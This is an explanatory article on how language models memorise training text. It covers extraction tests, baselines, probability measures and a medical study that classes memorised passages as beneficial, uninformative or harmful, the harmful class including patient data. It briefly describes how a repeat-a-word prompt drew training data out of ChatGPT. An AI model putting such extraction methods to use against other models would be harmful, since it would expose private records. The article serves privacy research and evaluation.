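# Classifying memorised content in language models by its usefulness and harm

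## What memorised text is and why it needs sorting

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. Most of what it outputs afterwards is new wording, but given the right opening, it can output a passage from its training data word for word, sometimes for several sentences. Researchers say a model has memorised training text when someone can extract that text, or something close to it, from the model.

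The memorised passages that language models reproduce vary greatly in value. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models adapted to medical text. The models reproduced drug instructions, a website's disclaimer and details from patients' hospital records, and the researchers sorted such output into beneficial, uninformative and harmful memorisation. Judging this classification requires knowing how models memorise passages and how researchers detect it.

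### How a model comes to hold text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "This is preposterous!" splits into six tokens because "preposterous" breaks into three (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, imagine a model trained on many fairy tales. After "once upon a", it might give "time" a probability of 95% and "midnight" a small one because Poe's "The Raven" was also in the training data.

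Developers usually train language models in stages, and a model can memorise text at any of them. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in a huge general collection of text. Continued pretraining does the same with raw text from one field. Meditron, one of the medical models that Li and colleagues tested, builds on the general model Llama 2, and its further training data included 46,000 clinical guidelines and 16.1 million abstracts of medical papers. Fine-tuning comes later and uses examples of a task, usually pairs of an input and a desired output, such as an exam question and its answer.

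A language model's parameters encode next-token probabilities rather than stored documents. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that one parameter may contribute to many things the model has learned, and that no index connects a training text to a location. A passage can still be recovered if the model gives its tokens high enough probabilities. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a continuation of fifty tokens, the chance of generating all fifty by random sampling is about one in a quadrillion if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 60% if it gives each one 0.99. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as an encoding of particular training sequences in the weights that makes those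 sequences very probable.

Like a PDF file, a language model is stored as numbers that people cannot read directly. A standard program can turn the PDF into pages, and the computer's file system records where the file is. A model has no list of the text it has memorised, so in practice researchers find that text by prompting the model.

### An extraction test, step by step

Suppose the training data contained this leaflet for an invented drug:

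> Take one Tarvolin tablet each morning with a full glass of water, at least thirty minutes before the first meal of the day. Do not lie down for an hour afterwards.

The tester cuts the passage after "water". The twelve words before the cut are the prefix, and the nineteen after it are the suffix. (Real tests count tokens rather than words.) The model receives only the prefix and generates a continuation, commonly by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The tester then compares the continuation with the suffix.

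If all nineteen words agree, the continuation is a match. If the model continues "at least thirty minutes before breakfast", the agreement ends after five words, and a model that had only seen many other leaflets might get that far. A continuation that differs only in having "lie flat" where the leaflet has "lie down" is harder to classify. Fourteen words agree, one differs, and the last four agree, but a strict rule treats this as a failure. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce a real near miss from an encyclopedia entry on a sea snail, in which the model got two full sentences exactly right and then produced the heading "Description" instead of "Distribution". A test that requires fifty identical tokens does not count that output as a match, so exact-match rates tend to understate how much a model has memorised.

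The suffix must also be absent from the prompt. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series when given the text and asked to, but Cooper and Grimmelmann show that it repeats a parody written for the occasion equally well, so this repetition shows only that the model can copy its prompt.

A prefix of fifty tokens and a suffix of fifty are the common choice. In the training data of one open model, GPT-Neo, fifty tokens came to about 25 words on average, more than a typical English sentence. Other set-ups are in use, however:

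- *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens of each.
- Li and colleagues gave prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, let the model run on for 500 more, and looked for an unbroken run of at least 30 or 50 tokens from the original.
- *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* applies the idea to 106 case descriptions from a published casebook. The researchers cut each case after its third sentence and again at its midpoint, and asked for the exact next sentences, to see whether the models already knew the cases they were about to diagnose.

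Rates from such different tests can be compared only with care. Some tests find little memorised text. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a large collection of Portuguese web text, more than 99% of samples matched the original for six consecutive words or fewer.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

People often use "memorised" both for what a model contains and for what it has been seen to output. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, distinguish the two. On their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This is a property of the model, fixed by training. Extraction occurs when a user sets out to get such a copy from the model and succeeds. Regurgitation occurs whenever the copy appears in the output, whatever the user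 intended. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorisation, but users can trigger regurgitation without meaning to, and a model may never output text it has memorised.

The tester with the Tarvolin leaflet was attempting extraction. A chatbot regurgitates the leaflet if it repeats the wording verbatim to a patient who asks how to take Tarvolin. If the chatbot's operator installs a filter that blocks the wording, neither extraction nor regurgitation occurs, but the model has still memorised the leaflet.

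The distinction between the text a model holds and the text it outputs matters in a well-known court case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and showed that GPT-4 had output long, nearly exact passages of its articles. OpenAI answered that such prompting was misuse and not typical of users. That answer is relevant to how often the model outputs the text and who is responsible when it does, but not to whether the model holds the text. The distinction has practical importance for a hospital, since a patient's history inside a model remains a risk to assess even if no clinician's question has yet caused the model to output it.

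Failing to extract a text also doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it. Researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began to output other text, some of it training data, at about 150 times its normal rate. It had memorised that training data before anyone tried this prompt. The measured rate also depends on how the text is generated. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a measurement on the Enron email collection and the model Pythia 2.8B, which found 1.3% of passages extractable by greedy decoding and up to 9.04% when the tester could sample many times and count any success. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the sampling settings made little difference to their rates. Both findings can be right, because trying a passage many times gives more chances to extract it than changing the settings does.

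Terminology in the technical literature is less tidy. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten definitions of memorisation. In its terms, the prefix-and-suffix test measures "discoverable" memorisation, which requires the tester to have the training text. The paper reserves "extractable" for text that someone could get the model to produce without already having it.

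### What makes it more likely

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorisation. Xiong and colleagues review work in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained after duplicates were removed. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact duplicate, and that the usual clean-up leaves near-duplicates in place. Larger models also tend to memorise more. On clinical guidelines, Li and colleagues found matches of at least 30 tokens for 10.48% of passages with the 7-billion-parameter Meditron and 21.78% with the 70-billion-parameter version. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports more memorisation at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion,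 in models trained under the same conditions. The evidence on size is thinner for fine-tuned models, according to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026).

Prefix length usually appears in the same list of causes, but it affects how easily stored text can be drawn out, not what the model has stored. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on hospital records, its measured memorisation rate rose from 2.29% with 50-token prefixes to 28.17% with 500-token ones. The rate also rose without fine-tuning, from zero to 7.24%, so part of the increase is probably text that a long prompt makes guessable. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models frequently repeated personal information even from ten-token prefixes.

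How alarming this is depends on the kind of training. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the danger of verbatim output from pretraining data is overrated, since exact extraction usually needs repetition and text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. This is a fair point about web-scale pretraining, where developers try to show the model each text once, but it applies poorly to fine-tuning on a few thousand records, because the training schedule repeats each record. Li and colleagues trained on their hospital records for up to ten passes, and in one model the rate rose from 7.53% after the seventh pass to 11.61% after the tenth. Stopping early helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the rate had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving on unseen records.

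### Why one total is not enough

Most studies reduce memorisation to a rate. For the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama, an older model, Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an extraction rate of 0.789%, which sounds small but corresponds to 2,934,762 different fifty-token sequences. Neither number shows what those sequences were. A rate of zero is not obviously the right target, either. Researchers have extracted the alphabetical list of the fifty US states from ChatGPT, and a model that failed to memorise this list and wrongly included "West Dakota" would be worse.

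A correctly recalled dosage instruction, a website disclaimer and a paragraph of a patient's history all add the same amount to the memorisation rate if each matches its source for fifty tokens. Li and colleagues found all three kinds of text. In the 800 fifty-token matches they read from the smaller Meditron, 118 had drug-related content and 192 were copies of a single disclaimer, which begins "WikiDoc is intended to be an educational tool". In a separate test, the Llama 3 model fine-tuned on hospital records reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, such as names and dates, across 10,000 outputs.

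The three texts call for different responses. A developer will want to keep the dosage instruction, and Li and colleagues advise checking that such knowledge survives later fine-tuning. For the disclaimer, they suggest removing duplicates from the training data and making it more varied. For the patient's history, they consider it necessary to remove identifiers automatically before training, but say this may not be enough and point to privacy-preserving training methods.

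A remedy for one kind of memorised text can also lower the total without reducing the most harmful kind. For example, two models might each reproduce 100 of 1,000 test passages, a rate of 10%. The first reproduces 55 dosage instructions, 44 disclaimers and one patient history. The second reproduces 20 dosage instructions, 44 disclaimers and 36 patient histories. Both developers remove duplicates from the training data and retrain, which eliminates only the disclaimers. Both rates fall to 5.6%, but the first model still reproduces one patient history and the second still reproduces 36.

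Sorting is meant to prevent that mistake, and the order of the work matters. An evaluator first defines each class, then establishes that the model stored a given passage rather than guessed a likely continuation, and then separates useful recall from boilerplate. Personal and clinical details, benchmark answers and copyrighted text each need a separate check, because the length of a match is a poor guide to the harm in those cases. Only once the passages have their labels can the evaluator decide what to change in the training data, the training method or the system around the model.

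## The three classes and the study behind them

Li and colleagues published their medical study in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, nine months after the preprint. The paper gives a definition, examples and a recommended response for each class, and a risk level for two of the three. Some of the wording refers to generalisation, a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data.

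| | Beneficial | Uninformative | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Accurate recall of knowledge about the field or task that helps the model get medical facts and reasoning right | Repetition of boilerplate or template wording that adds little knowledge of the field or task | Reproduction of sensitive information, or of content specific to one dataset, that reduces generalisation, violates privacy policies and creates risks in later use |
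| Examples | Links between genes and diseases; diagnostic criteria; literature cited as evidence; knowledge gained in fine-tuning | Disclaimers; redistribution notices; section headings; instructions for formatting references | Patient details; clinical notes repeated verbatim; answer options from exam questions |
| Risk | None given (marked "recommend") | Low to intermediate | High |
| Response | Strengthen it in training, for instance with objectives that link related concepts; check that it survives later fine-tuning | Remove duplicates and choose more varied training examples; train the model to reason | Penalise dataset-specific memorisation in training; remove identifiers automatically; consider privacy-preserving methods |

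### How the study worked

To study continued pretraining, the researchers tested six versions of four medical models: PMC-LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters), Meditron (7 and 70 billion), Me-LLaMA (13 billion) and Med-Llama-3 (8 billion). The weights and training texts of all four are public, so the researchers could compare outputs with the originals. PMC-LLaMA's developers had trained it on 4.8 million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Meditron's training data included guidelines, abstracts, articles and 494,000 general documents, and Me-LLaMA's included MIMIC-III, a database of hospital notes. Testing every passage would have taken too much computing, so the researchers drew 100 passages at random from each dataset and repeated the draw 100 times.

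All four models were built from Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3, and the researchers ran the same test on those general models as a baseline. Meta has not released the training data for either one, and it might contain some of the same medical texts. The researchers therefore added a second baseline, the original LLaMA, whose training data are public and do not overlap with the medical collections. They advise against ranking the medical models against one another, because each was trained on different data.

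The exam part of the study used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which has about 194,000 questions. The researchers fine-tuned models on these questions or used versions that the original developers had already fine-tuned. They removed one answer option at random from a question, showed the model the rest and asked it for another option. Besides the medical models, they tested the general models Llama 3 and gpt-oss-20B this way.

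Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3, on inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They sampled 13,000 patients admitted through an emergency department between 2014 and 2024 and used each patient's most recent record. They trained the models to list diagnoses from the history of the illness and the laboratory results, using 10,000 records for training, 2,000 to decide when to stop training and 1,000 to measure accuracy. They left the patients' identifiers in to measure directly how much of this information the models would reproduce. An automatic detector searched 10,000 outputs for protected health information, and the researchers checked every hit against the original record. They also read 200 outputs for sensitive details outside the standard categories, such as substance use and family relationships.

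The models date from 2023 to August 2025, when the newest, gpt-oss-20B, was released. Memorisation rates may well differ in later models. The class definitions don't depend on those rates, but they do seem to reflect the study's design. The guideline text and disclaimers came from continued pretraining, the answer options from the exam questions, and the patient details from the hospital records, so a passage's dataset largely determined its class. The researchers set out the classes in their discussion to organise the experimental results, and they had little need to deal with passages that fit two classes. Anyone who labels a sample from mixed data will probably find such passages.

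### Where the classes overlap and what they leave out

The three definitions use four different tests. Beneficial recall must be accurate. Uninformative text adds little new knowledge. Harmful text is sensitive, or it is specific to one dataset and makes the model generalise worse. The result of one test does not determine the result of another, so a passage can meet two definitions or none.

Generalisation is the hardest of the four to apply because it is a property of the whole model, which evaluators measure on unseen cases. A reader can't judge it from a single passage, as they can, at least roughly, with accuracy and sensitivity. It also fails to separate the classes, because the paper attributes poor generalisation to uninformative memorisation too. The paper's example is a version of PMC-LLaMA that repeated long stretches of its exam training data, which looks more like the dataset-specific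 content of the harmful class.

The word "and" in the definition of harmful memorisation causes a smaller problem. Read literally, the definition covers only passages that reduce generalisation, violate privacy policies and create risks in later use, all at once. One of the paper's examples is a wrong answer option from an exam, which violates nobody's privacy, so the definition works only if any one of the three effects is enough.

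Some passages fit none of the three classes. A faithful copy of a false claim from a withdrawn paper is neither accurate knowledge nor boilerplate, and it exposes no one. An accurate paragraph about medieval shipbuilding, which a medical model might have memorised from its general documents, is no use to a doctor but isn't boilerplate either. None of the definitions mentions copyright.

Suppose that a 2012 guideline set the starting dose of Tarvolin, an invented drug, at two tablets, a 2024 revision cut it to one, and a model reproduces the 2012 sentence word for word. The copy is accurate, but the advice is now wrong. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, count reliance on outdated knowledge among the undesirable effects of memorisation. Giving the model the new guideline in the prompt may not solve the problem, because memorised facts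 can hinder a model from using new information, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). However, someone reviewing whether a doctor prescribed correctly in 2015 needs exactly the 2012 sentence. Whether the passage is beneficial therefore depends on its use and the date in question.

The second case is a disclaimer that ends with a doctor's name: "This page does not replace medical advice. Reviewed by Dr Anna Keller." The wording is boilerplate, but the standards the medical study followed classify clinicians' names as protected health information because they can help to identify a patient indirectly. That makes sense for a hospital note, but on a public web page any visitor can already read the name. Hartmann and colleagues give the similar example of an emergency service's phone number, which has the same form as a private number.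 They also cite an argument that a leaked address may do no harm if nothing links it to the resident. The evaluator therefore has to know where the disclaimer came from and what else the model reproduces with it.

The third is a rare case report. A journal article describes a 34-year-old beekeeper from a named village who developed heart failure after taking Tarvolin, a reaction no doctor had recorded before. Knowing about the reaction could save a life, but anyone in the village can tell who the patient is. Deleting the name would hardly help, because patients with unique conditions are easy to pick out even in de-identified data, according to MIT News, which quotes the researcher Sana Tonekaboni: "Once you identify them, you know a lot more." Even if the beekeeper agreed to publication in a journal, a model may repeat the details in a setting that neither the patient nor the journal intended.

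Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, propose tests to distinguish generalisation from harmful memorisation in models trained on health records. Such tests could help show whether a model has memorised a particular patient's details or inferred them from similar patients. They would not settle how to classify a passage that is both worth knowing and dangerous to repeat. The recommended responses conflict for such a passage, because developers are advised to strengthen beneficial memorisation and penalise harmful memorisation.

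### Sorting by effect and by kind

Satvaty and colleagues sort memorisation by whether it is desirable. Their survey, which draws on 120 papers, lists six undesirable effects:

- exposure of personal information
- leaks of secrets such as passwords
- copyright violation
- bias
- inflated scores on benchmarks
- worse performance where a task needs reasoning or current facts

In the study, the desirable class covers knowledge, grammar and vocabulary, behaviour that developers instil on purpose, and traces that let outsiders check what a model learned from.

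This list is most useful as a check for harms that a medical scheme can miss. It includes passwords, copyright and outdated facts, which are absent from the three definitions. It is less useful for labelling a passage, because several entries, such as grammar and bias, describe effects spread over a whole model. It also has no separate entry for boilerplate, although the researchers say elsewhere in the survey that it is essential to distinguish trivial sequences from meaningful ones.

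The entry on traces also shows that text can be uninformative to one reader and useful to another. The smaller Meditron's many copies of the WikiDoc disclaimer contain no medical information for a doctor, but they give an auditor good evidence that WikiDoc pages were in the training data. Some developers plant meaningless text for this purpose. The benchmark BIG-bench includes a random string, and a model that assigns the string an unusually high probability was probably trained on the benchmark. Satvaty and colleagues accept that a verdict depends on who is judging and in what context. They also conclude that even useful memorisation "always carries an undesirable risk". That fits the case of the beekeeper, but it seems too strong for a list of the fifty US states.

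Hartmann and colleagues sort memorised content into six kinds: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, statistical properties of the training data, and alignment goals (behaviour that developers train into a model, such as helpfulness). They describe good and bad consequences of each for performance, privacy, security, copyright and auditing. Memorised facts, for example, let a model answer questions but can expose personal information. They raise no obvious copyright issue, because copyright protects only the expression of a fact. A memorised writing style lets a model make an email more formal, but it could also help someone identify the author of an anonymous text or impersonate a colleague.

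An evaluator can use this scheme to choose the right test. Comparing a continuation with the original suffix detects little besides verbatim text. A dosage instruction is valuable for the fact it states, so a model that gives the correct dose in its own words serves a patient equally well, even though it scores zero on a fifty-token match. The beneficial class in the medical study already includes this sort of knowledge. The researchers cited the models' better diagnoses after fine-tuning as evidence that they had learned useful task knowledge, which matching passages could not have shown. A sample made up only of verbatim matches will therefore miss much of what is beneficial.

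Such a sample can also miss harm. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training text that contains John Smith's phone number, and a model that outputs his name and number in a quite different sentence. No long run of words matches the training text, but the model has still revealed the number.

Researchers have also sorted memorised text by its cause, such as frequent repetition or a predictable pattern. The cause is relevant to whether a model stored a passage at all. None of these schemes replaces the three classes, because none gives a developer a short list of labels for passages and a response to each label.

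### An order of questions

The three classes are easier to apply if the evaluator asks about harm and usefulness separately. The evaluator first records the model's intended use and the labelling date, because the Tarvolin guideline would get a different label in 2013 or in a model for reviewing old prescriptions. The evaluator then answers all five questions about each passage, even if an early answer already determines the label.

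1. Could the passage expose a person, either alone or together with details that are easy to find? If so, label it harmful and note "exposure" as the reason.
2. Would repeating it break a rule, such as copyright, a licence or a duty of confidentiality? If so, label it harmful and note "rule".
3. Does it belong to a test or a dataset rather than to the subject? If so, label it harmful and note "dataset".
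4. Does it state something about the subject that the model's users need? If it is correct and current, label it beneficial. If it is wrong or out of date, label it harmful and note "misleading".
5. Is it standard text that many documents share, or does it still have no label? In either case, label it uninformative.

The last question guarantees that every passage gets a label. Here is how some passages come out for a model that advises doctors today, assuming that copyright is no obstacle:

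| Passage | Label |
|---|---|
| The current Tarvolin instruction | Beneficial |
| The 2012 Tarvolin dose | Harmful (misleading) |
| A web disclaimer with its reviewer's name | Uninformative |
| A standard line with a doctor's name, from a patient's scan report | Harmful (exposure) and uninformative |
| The beekeeper's case report | Harmful (exposure) and beneficial |
| A wrong answer option from an exam | Harmful (dataset) |
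| The paragraph on shipbuilding | Uninformative |

This procedure widens two of the classes that Li and colleagues defined. Uninformative memorisation now includes accurate text that is of no use for the model's purpose, and harmful memorisation includes false or outdated statements. The second change is open to question because the fault seems to lie largely in the training data, not in memorisation. A model that had learned the 2012 dose without memorising the sentence would give the same bad advice. The procedure therefore notes why a passage is harmful. Penalising verbatim recall would do little about an old dose, and a developer would do better to remove the superseded guideline or mark it with its date.

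Labelling the beekeeper's report as both useful and harmful lets a developer look for a way to keep its warning about heart failure, perhaps by training on a summary that leaves out the village and the occupation. Giving each passage one label and letting harm take priority would be simpler, but the report would then count only as harmful, and a developer who suppressed every harmful passage could lose the warning along with the patient's details.

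The questions still require judgement. The first is the hardest because what is "easy to find" about a patient depends on who is looking, and a villager needs far less information than a stranger to identify the patient. Two careful evaluators could disagree about the beekeeper if the article gave only a region. Asking about exposure separately shows what they disagree about, whereas a single choice among three classes would mix that disagreement with any disagreement about how useful the report is.

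Double labels also make the shares add up to more than 100%. Suppose an evaluator labels 200 passages and finds 90 beneficial, 80 uninformative and 50 harmful, with 20 passages carrying two labels. The shares are 45%, 40% and 25%, which total 110%. The evaluator should also report that 10% of passages have two labels, and say which two, because 20 instructive reports about identifiable patients (beneficial and harmful) need more care than 20 standard lines with a doctor's name (uninformative and harmful).

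## Checking whether a passage was stored or could be guessed

All three labels describe memorised text, so an evaluator has to establish that the model memorised a passage before labelling it. Matching output doesn't establish this, because the model may have guessed the passage. Guessing here means giving the right continuation a high probability because of patterns learned from other texts. For example, given the opening "Take one Tarvolin tablet each morning with a full glass of", almost any language model will continue with "water", even if its training data never mentioned Tarvolin. Long passages are harder to guess than short ones, but drug leaflets, disclaimers and hospital notes contain so much standard phrasing that a model may guess even thirty tokens in a row.

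### How the settings change the count

Li and colleagues report each result for matching runs of at least 30 tokens and of at least 50. On clinical guidelines, the stricter threshold lowers the rate of the 7-billion-parameter Meditron from 10.48% to 8.85%, removing about a sixth of its matches. Llama 2, Meditron's baseline, falls from 1.23% to 0.55% and Llama 3 from 5.77% to 2.22%, so both lose more than half. These larger drops are what one would expect if many of the general models' shorter matches were lucky guesses at standard wording. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens of output as evidence of extraction, according to *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). Thresholds of this kind don't suit very short items, such as a patient's name or an answer option that a model regenerates.

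The length of the output matters too. Li and colleagues let each model generate 500 tokens and counted a matching run anywhere in them, which gives a model more chances to match than a test of only the next fifty tokens. With 50-token prefixes, the first 100 tokens of output account for 8.38 percentage points of Meditron's 10.48% rate, and the next 100 for only 0.75. Output after the first 100 tokens raised the rate by about a quarter. The long output is still a reason for caution about the researchers' claim that medical models memorise far more than general ones, for which they cite rates of about 0.1%. That figure comes from other tests on other text, and Meditron's own rate on journal articles is only 0.25%.

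A longer prefix makes a passage easier for a model to reproduce, whether from memory or by guessing. With 500-token prefixes from the hospital records, the Llama 3 model that had never trained on them reached about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's rate. Li and colleagues regard 50 tokens as a realistic amount of text for an outsider to have and 500 as a worst case. An evaluator can reasonably use both lengths if the baseline model gets the same prefixes.

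Exact matching misses some stored text. In one abstract from Meditron's training data, newer stents "are associated with lower MACE" (a group of serious heart complications) than older ones. Meditron's output changed "are" to "were" and added "incidence of" after "lower", but the rest of the long sentence was identical. It failed the exact test but scored 0.82 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

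Li and colleagues also compared meaning, and concluded from both kinds of measure that memorisation is probably more common than exact matching suggests. But similar meaning is weak evidence that a model stored a particular passage, because two paragraphs about the same drug resemble each other anyway. On the clinical guidelines, Meditron's rate of 30-token matches was more than eight times Llama 2's, yet its average on BERTScore, one of the measures of meaning, was 0.711 compared with Llama 2's 0.668.

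Near matches also need care in medicine. If a model outputs a paragraph identical to one in the Tarvolin leaflet, except with "two tablets" in place of "one tablet", it has very probably stored the leaflet, but the output is still bad advice.

### From a single output to a probability

Greedy decoding produces one continuation for each prefix, and the tester records a success or a failure. The alternative is to calculate how likely the model is to produce the correct suffix. For a suffix of T tokens,

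P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where each p is the probability of one suffix token given everything before it. The tester doesn't have to generate any text. A single pass of the whole passage through the model gives the probability of every token in its place, and the tester multiplies those that belong to the suffix.

Suppose the prefix from the Tarvolin leaflet ends with "Do not" and the suffix is "lie down for an hour". To keep the example small, treat each word as one token, with these probabilities:

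| Token | lie | down | for | an | hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product is about 0.31. Suppose that after "lie" the model gives "flat" a probability of 0.50, slightly more than "down". Greedy decoding always chooses "flat", so an exact test records a failure. But if the tester samples at random, the model will produce the leaflet's exact words nearly one time in three. If the remaining words are as probable after "flat" as after "down", the version with "flat" has a probability of about 0.35, and the model will produce one of the two versions in about two samples out of three.

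*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports a test of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA. The greedy continuation has a probability of 0.1477 and differs from the novel only by ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431, so the model produces it about once in seven attempts, but a greedy exact-match test would have missed it. A third close version has a probability of 0.0671, which brings the total to 0.3579, and other near matches would raise it.

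The paper counts a passage as extractable if the probability of generating its suffix is at least 0.001, a threshold that earlier work had found to be conservative. This probability assumes that each token is sampled from the 40 most probable candidates. To reach 0.001 over fifty tokens, the correct tokens need a probability of about 0.87 on average. Over thirty tokens, 0.79 is enough, so a shorter suffix makes the same threshold easier to pass.

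A passage with a one-in-a-thousand probability of being generated has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Evaluators can also use these probabilities to rank passages by risk, whereas a yes-or-no count treats likely and unlikely passages as equal. Cooper and colleagues compare a passage with a probability of 0.5, which should appear about once in two samples, with one at 0.002, which should appear about once in 500.

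Near matches are much harder to test this way, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every version that is close enough. If two tokens out of fifty may differ and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion versions. Sampling is slow as well. If the close versions have a total probability of 0.01, the tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. A reliable estimate for a passage at the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples.

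The paper uses a form of beam search, which keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the rest. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close to the original. This takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples, and it can only underestimate the true probability, because the total omits any close version that was dropped. With this method, the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from the model OLMo 2 32B rose to 2.57%, compared with 1.42% for exact matches alone. A few passages had a probability of zero for the exact text but more than 0.85 for a near match, so a test for exact matches would have missed text that the model closely reproduces more than 85% of the time.

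A looser match is easier to guess, so the baseline model should be tested with the same tolerance. A high probability does not by itself show that a passage was stored, because any competent model will give a very high probability to the continuation of a list that counts upwards from one.

### Subtracting what another model would produce

The usual way to allow for guessing is to run the same test on a comparable model that did not train on the text, and subtract its rate. These are the results on clinical guidelines with 50-token prefixes, for two medical models and the general models behind them:

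| | Runs of 30 tokens or more | Runs of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron (7 billion parameters) | 10.48% | 8.85% |
| Llama 2 (baseline) | 1.23% | 0.55% |
| **Excess over baseline** | **9.25 points** | **8.30 points** |
| Med-Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 11.33% | 8.80% |
| Llama 3 (baseline) | 5.77% | 2.22% |
| **Excess over baseline** | **5.56 points** | **6.58 points** |

At 30 tokens, Med-Llama-3 has a higher raw rate than Meditron. After the baselines are subtracted, Meditron is higher, at 9.25 points compared with 5.56 for Med-Llama-3. This is because Llama 3 could already reproduce a good deal of guideline text before its medical training, while Llama 2 could reproduce very little.

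The raw rate shows how much guideline text a user could get out of the model, and the excess shows how much the medical training seems to have added. Neither measures how much the model has stored, because nobody outside Meta knows why Llama 3 scores 5.77%. Subtracting that score correctly removes guessed text if Llama 3 is just good at guessing medical prose. But if it memorised guidelines during its own pretraining, Med-Llama-3 probably still holds many of them, and the subtraction removes stored text from the count.

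The original LLaMA, the study's second baseline, scores 1.30% on the same passages. Meditron exceeds that by 9.18 points and Med-Llama-3 by 10.03, so the order reverses again. This older model is probably worse at guessing than Llama 3, which would make 10.03 too high. Med-Llama-3 probably stored between 5.56% and 10.03% of the passages. Meditron's figure seems much more certain because its two baselines give nearly the same result. The ranking is not very reliable, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the medical models with one another.

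The problem is more severe for abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical literature. Meditron reproduced 0.50% of them and Llama 2 reproduced 0.51%, an excess of −0.01 percentage points. Li and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had already trained on these abstracts, because in other studies Meditron did hardly better than Llama 2 on tasks built from the same source. If so, the medical training added no measurable verbatim recall, but Meditron may still have memorised some abstracts. The original LLaMA reproduced 0.35%, which gives an excess of 0.15 percentage points. Another possible explanation is that Meditron saw each of the roughly 16 million abstracts too rarely to memorise many of them. Under either explanation, the raw rate is an upper limit on the memorisation this test found, about one abstract in 200.

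Meditron's developers also mixed some general documents into its training data. On these, Meditron's rate is 1.95%, 0.32 points below Llama 2's 2.27%. The documents came from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the original LLaMA's training data, so both baseline models were probably trained on some of the same text.

A baseline can also underestimate how much a model could guess if it wasn't trained on similar text. Me-LLaMA reproduced 15.32% of the hospital notes from MIMIC-III, while Llama 2 reproduced only 0.10%. But Me-LLaMA, unlike Llama 2, was trained on a very large number of these notes, and may have learned the hospital's standard phrasing well enough to guess a paragraph it had not stored. The excess of 15.22 points may therefore include guessed passages as well as stored ones. At 50 tokens, Me-LLaMA's rate drops to 5.41%, which would fit a model that reproduces many short standard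 stretches. The baseline also has only 7 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for Me-LLaMA and 70 billion for the larger Meditron, and larger models are generally better at guessing.

Finally, subtracting one model's match rate from another's doesn't show which passages account for the difference, and an evaluator has to label individual passages. Suppose Meditron matches 1,048 of 10,000 passages and Llama 2 matches 123. The difference is 9.25 percentage points, however many matches the two models share. If Meditron matches all 123 of the passages Llama 2 does, it also matches 925 that Llama 2 doesn't. If they share only 60, Meditron matches 988 that Llama 2 doesn't, and no longer matches 63 that Llama 2 does. The evaluator should therefore run both models on the same passages and record both results for each one.

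### Removing the passage and training again

The cleanest baseline is the same model trained again on the same data without the passage. This is too expensive for most large models, but Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did it with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had 151,598 such sequences. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

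When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new model could still complete up to about 40% of the sequences. They found near-duplicates still in the data for every such sequence they checked by hand. When they instead deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the model could still complete about 1%, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage independently.

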